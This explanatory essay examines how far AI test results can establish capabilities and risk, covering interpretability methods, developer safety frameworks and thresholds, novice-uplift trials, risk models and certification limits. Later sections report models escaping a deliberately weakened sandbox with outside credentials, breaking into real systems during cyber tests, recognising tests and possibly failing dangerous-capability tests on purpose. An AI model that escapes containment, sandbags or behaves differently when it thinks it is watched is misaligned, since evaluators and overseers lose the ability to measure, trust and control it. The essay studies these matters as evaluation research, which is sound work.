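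We also can't estimate how hard a project is for an AI from how long it takes a person. On the Remote Labor Index, agents don't succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even success on all the projects wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what a client wants and respond when the client's plans change. We would need evidence about those parts of the job too before concluding that an AI could replace the architect.

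### Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One might add numbers while another recalls sums from its training data. If every sum on a test appeared in that data, their scores won't distinguish them. Researchers can sometimes tell such models apart by looking for the steps of an algorithm in a model's internal states.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the leading method, causal abstraction, which uses a map from the internal states of a neural network to the steps of an algorithm. Changing a step in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding state in the network. The map is thus a bridge principle between the lower-level network and the higher-level algorithm.

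Suppose we think a network works out 2 + 3 + 4 by adding 2 and 3 and then adding 4 to the subtotal. To test this:

1. Run the network on 2 + 3 + 4.
2. Run it on 6 + 1 + 5, and find the part of its internal state that the map links to the subtotal, which is now 7.
3. Copy that part into the first run and let the network finish.

If we are right, the network should answer 11 (7 + 4) instead of 9. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and record how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

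The subtotal may be spread over many of the network's artificial neurons. Researchers therefore re-describe the state with a new set of numbers, swap the ones that represent the subtotal, and convert the result back. They usually allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, but Sutter and colleagues show that the method is useless without some restriction, because if we allow any map at all, we can match any network to any algorithm. Their proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, including that different inputs always produce different internal states. Roughly, a complicated enough map can then work out which input the network received and carry out the algorithm itself, just as the prompt with the hint did the sum that the model was supposed to do.

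They also showed this by experiment, using a task in which a model has to continue sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough map, they perfectly matched an algorithm that solves the task to untrained language models with random internal settings, which couldn't do it. Moulines objected that a mathematical match between two theories might be due to chance, but here a match is practically guaranteed, so we learn nothing from finding one.

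Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but could miss steps that a network represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* reports that small networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, but that nobody had yet found a large language model that used one for a step in an algorithm. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, though failing to find a step with a linear map doesn't prove that the step is absent.

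The choice of higher-level terms can also affect how simple the map between levels is. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello at first needed a non-linear map to read off which squares were black and which were white. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear map was enough to read off which squares belonged to the player about to move.

Sutter and colleagues found that as a language model learned the task about Mary and John, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match. This could help separate real matches from empty ones. Researchers can try the same type of map on a trained network and an untrained one, and if it works only on the trained one, the match is evidence about what the network has learned. But there is no agreed rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map.

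Internal evidence is currently most useful for narrow tasks where researchers can state the rival algorithms exactly. For example, it could show whether a model that does well on an addition test is calculating the answers or recalling them from memory. Freiesleben notes that most findings so far are similarly narrow, such as how a model adds numbers or represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can write down an algorithm for designing a bathroom to a client's taste, so researchers have nothing yet to map a model's internal states onto. For broad capabilities such as reasoning or freelance work, evaluators must still rely mainly on how models behave in tests.

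## Can test results fix an AI model's level of risk?

An AI model's risk does not supervene on the results of tests run without its filters, because two systems can have the same results and differ in risk. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters, which block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks. Fable is also broadly available, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Tests without the filters give the same results for both versions, but a criminal with access could do more harm with Mythos.

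Getting from a test score to a level of risk takes at least three links. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on an exam about locks. The first link is from the score to a capability, such as explaining how to pick a given lock. The second is from the capability to what people could do with it. A burglar might follow the explanation, or might lack the patience and steady hands. The third is from what people could do to expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If burglars already get in by breaking windows, a better guide to locks may hardly change the number of burglaries.

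For risks that come from the model's own behaviour, the middle link is about what the model could do by itself and whether it would do it.

### Why developers look for failed tests

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, so evaluators use proxies, such as written questions about laboratory work. Passing these tests is a sign of greater risk.

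The most useful premise is that any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon would do well on the questions. If that is true, a model that does badly despite a serious effort to get its best performance lacks the dangerous capability. The reverse premise, that any model that does well could give such help, is much less plausible, because a model might answer the questions well and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.

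Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous. Dangerous models pass the proxy test 99 per cent of the time, and the others pass half the time. A model that fails has only a 0.2 per cent probability of being dangerous. A model that passes has an 18 per cent probability, so it is probably not dangerous, but 18 per cent is far too high to ignore. (These figures are invented.)

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025. Its rules at the time required stronger safeguards, called the ASL-3 Standard, if a model reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic had determined that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but it could not yet say the same of Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with the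 safeguards, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company as calling its activation of safeguards for Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had told *TIME* that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. That result removed a reason for thinking the model safe, but it didn't show that a novice could succeed with its help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which were meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

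A proxy test no longer helps rule out danger once every new model passes it. By February 2026 Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on sabotage risk instead of relying on those assessments alone.

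### The thresholds in 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. The last column of this table gives Anthropic's judgements from September and November 2026.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Met |
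| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Not met, with some uncertainty |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Risk is low |
| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Not met by Mythos 5.2 |

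None of these thresholds is a test score. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because it thought they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It now asks what a developer can argue from all the evidence. For example, once a model meets the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

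The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps a more formal role for scores. It sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to such harm. High capability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. For its automated tests, OpenAI chooses scores that indicate a model *may* have reached a level. It then examines any model that reaches such a score more closely, so the score alone does not determine the model's level.

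In July 2025, OpenAI applied the same caution as Anthropic and treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to classify a model even when people agree on much of the evidence. Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier rate. If the old rate multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), complains that Anthropic could not confidently place the model below this threshold. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by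 a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

That estimate does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's figure is for a different, unreleased model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close. Anthropic had also specified in July that AI progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If AI doubles the speed of research while other sources of progress run out, the overall pace could stay the same and the threshold would not be crossed. This makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the judgement depend on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

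METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, repeats a claim that by November 10 Anthropic's share filing said the company "has met" its threshold for accelerated development. If that is right, the judgement about Mythos 5.2 could still be correct, since a stronger internal model could have met the threshold.

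### What novices did with an AI's help

Linking a model's capability to what people can do with it requires evidence about people. The best direct evidence so far comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025.

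The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks, which 4 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 without it (6.6 per cent) did. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.62.

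These results count against a large effect from the models of mid-2025, which already did well on written biology tests. They are weak evidence against a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it more than three times out of four. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

A later exercise with Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes from the system card, had a different result: the model saved people a lot of time, but on work that would probably not have succeeded. Teams had 16 hours to write a report on a scientific problem. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the reports without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored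 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are estimates by participants and graders, so they are less reliable than a comparison between two groups, but they concern a much stronger model than the trial did.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Even with a reliable measure of how much a model helps people, we could not estimate how much harm to expect without also knowing how many people want to do harm, how often they would try, and what obstacles they face.

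SaferAI, a research organization, tries to supply these numbers in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. For each kind, it estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do.

In a simplified version of the calculation, 100 groups each make 2 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success causes a million dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 1 million dollars, or 10 million dollars a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected damage rises to 19.2 million dollars a year.

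Connecting these quantities to a model's test scores is the difficult part. SaferAI uses Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses security flaws in real software. It asked human experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity. The experts used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates independently, see the group's answers and revise their own. SaferAI also had language models act as experts. A computer then drew random values from the ranges of these estimates many thousands of times to produce a range for the final risk.

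The numbers that link benchmark scores to harm come mainly from experts' judgement, not from counts of attacks by people who used each AI model. The errors in these estimates also multiply. If four quantities are multiplied together and each could be twice or half its estimate, the expected damage could be 16 times larger or smaller. The risk model is still useful because someone who disagrees with its result can find out which estimate is responsible, which an overall verdict of "low risk" does not allow. But its final range is no more reliable than the experts' guesses about what a benchmark score means for a real attacker.

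### What a finite test can certify

Some safety claims cover every situation in which people might use a model, which is more situations than any evaluator can test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They assume that evaluators know exactly which tasks belong to the family but can see only the model's responses, not how it works inside.

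Test results can fix a model's average error rate for different groups of users. Suppose one group of customers asks 80 per cent coding questions and 20 per cent medical ones, while a second group asks 20 per cent coding questions and 80 per cent medical ones. We test a model on an equal mixture and find that it gets 1 per cent of the coding questions wrong and 5 per cent of the medical ones. Because the two groups' questions overlap, we can use this one test to calculate an error rate of 1.8 per cent for the first group (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) and 4.2 per cent for the second.

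Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity V, which is small when one mixture of questions covers every group well. To estimate the error rate of each of m groups to within a margin ε, the number of tests needed is at most proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the chance that we accept of missing the margin for some group. In the example V is only 0.36. The formula contains the logarithm of m, so adding more groups costs little if V stays small. If the groups have nothing in common, though, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of groups. And if a third group asks about tax law, which is not in the test at all, no calculation from the other answers can give its error rate. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many tests in any case.

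Test results are much worse at establishing that a model never fails, or fails on at most a certain number of inputs. Suppose each input consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, which allows about 1.1 trillion different inputs. One program never fails, while another fails on a single unbroken run of about a million inputs at an unknown location. If we try 270,000 inputs, the chance that we hit the run is at most 25 per cent. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help, because the program's other answers don't reveal where the run is. The faulty program can be simple, since it only has to check whether a number lies between two limits.

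An ordinary user of that program would see a failure about once in 1.1 million tries, which may be acceptable. But someone who discovers the run can make the program fail every time. Tests of average behaviour are therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse, where people look for the exceptions.

The proof is about simple logical circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect but do not prove that something similar holds for language models. It also assumes that a fault could be anywhere. If we knew that faults followed a pattern, a few tests could be enough. For example, suppose a program should always answer 0, but a faulty version answers 1 when some fixed selection of the 40 facts contains an odd number of yeses, and 0 otherwise. The faulty version is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so the chance that ten random tests all miss the fault is 1 in 1,024. Nobody knows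 of a comparable pattern in the failures of language models. Evidence from inside a model might reveal one, and the proof does not apply to evaluators who can look inside.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these calculations depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. Unlike a thermometer, a language model can often recognize signs of a test, such as a fictional company with an implausibly convenient set of passwords.

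Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is much lower than for the earlier Mythos models, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

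cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to another figure in the system card. Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal states to check records of its behaviour in automated audits. In 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

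The estimated risk depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 3 of 100 test runs and suspects a test in 40 of them. If suspicion makes no difference, 3 per cent is a fair estimate for real use. If suspicion always prevents the model from breaking the rule, all 3 violations came from the other 60 runs, and the rate in real use could be 5 per cent. This assumes that those 60 runs resemble real use. If the model becomes suspicious mainly when the stakes are high, those runs provide little evidence about high-stakes cases, which matter most.

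Suspicion could also make behaviour worse. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in mid-2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is at stake would look more dangerous in tests than it is in use. So adding a safety margin to every result can't correct for suspicion, and researchers need to measure its effect on each kind of behaviour. One way would be to remove clues that a scenario is a test, or weaken the internal state that represents suspicion, and see what the model does.

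Test awareness can also undermine the rule-out inference. Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model did its best, and a model that recognized a test of dangerous skills might fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that test awareness might be more common than it believes.

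### METR's review of the case for low risk

That report gives several arguments for low risk, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if it had. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. A risk level of this kind describes both the models and how much the company trusts its evidence about them.

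In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk as of July was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

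To show that a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, we only need to show that it lacks some ability the plan requires. It is harder to show that the model wouldn't carry one out if it could, because we need to know how it behaves across an open-ended range of situations, including ones it doesn't classify as tests. The argument from limited capabilities is therefore stronger today, but it weakens as models become more capable.

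Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Developers have a good argument for adding safeguards on such evidence. In the proxy test, a model that passes has an 18 per cent probability of being dangerous. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 100 units of harm from a dangerous model, their expected benefit after a pass is 18 units, so they are well worth having even though the model is probably harmless. After a fail, the expected benefit is only about 0.2 units, which is less than the cost. The developer needs to know only whether the probability of danger is above 1 per cent, not which models are dangerous.

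In 2025, Anthropic added a practical reason for using the safeguards early, which let it test and improve them before it needed them. Safeguards do hinder people with legitimate work, but this burden can be reduced. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust.

This reasoning does not justify releasing a model whose remaining risk nobody can measure well. To justify such a release, Anthropic argues instead that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive adds that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that developers can make the risks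 very small with the right choices. He thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants development to slow down.

Every developer can use the argument about competitors, and if they all do, the total risk may be high even though each company's contribution looks small. Anthropic partly recognizes this problem in its policy. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that rests largely on a comparison with competitors. These measures make the reasoning easier to criticize but don't reduce the risk.

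A second difficulty is that without a fixed score, a developer can always find that its latest model falls just short of the next threshold. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the second biology threshold, but describes such judgements as "a function of vibes" and wants to know what result would have triggered it. Anthropic has a fair reason for not relying on fixed scores, since a test chosen in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". But a developer could still say in advance which results would change its mind, and explain why if it later disregarded them.

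Some precautions don't depend on classifying a model correctly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no security or safety risk prompted the delay, and that the company will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research their successors. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has also put off the general release of some advanced models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Evaluators could use that time to look for failures that earlier tests missed, whether the model seemed to fall above or below a threshold.
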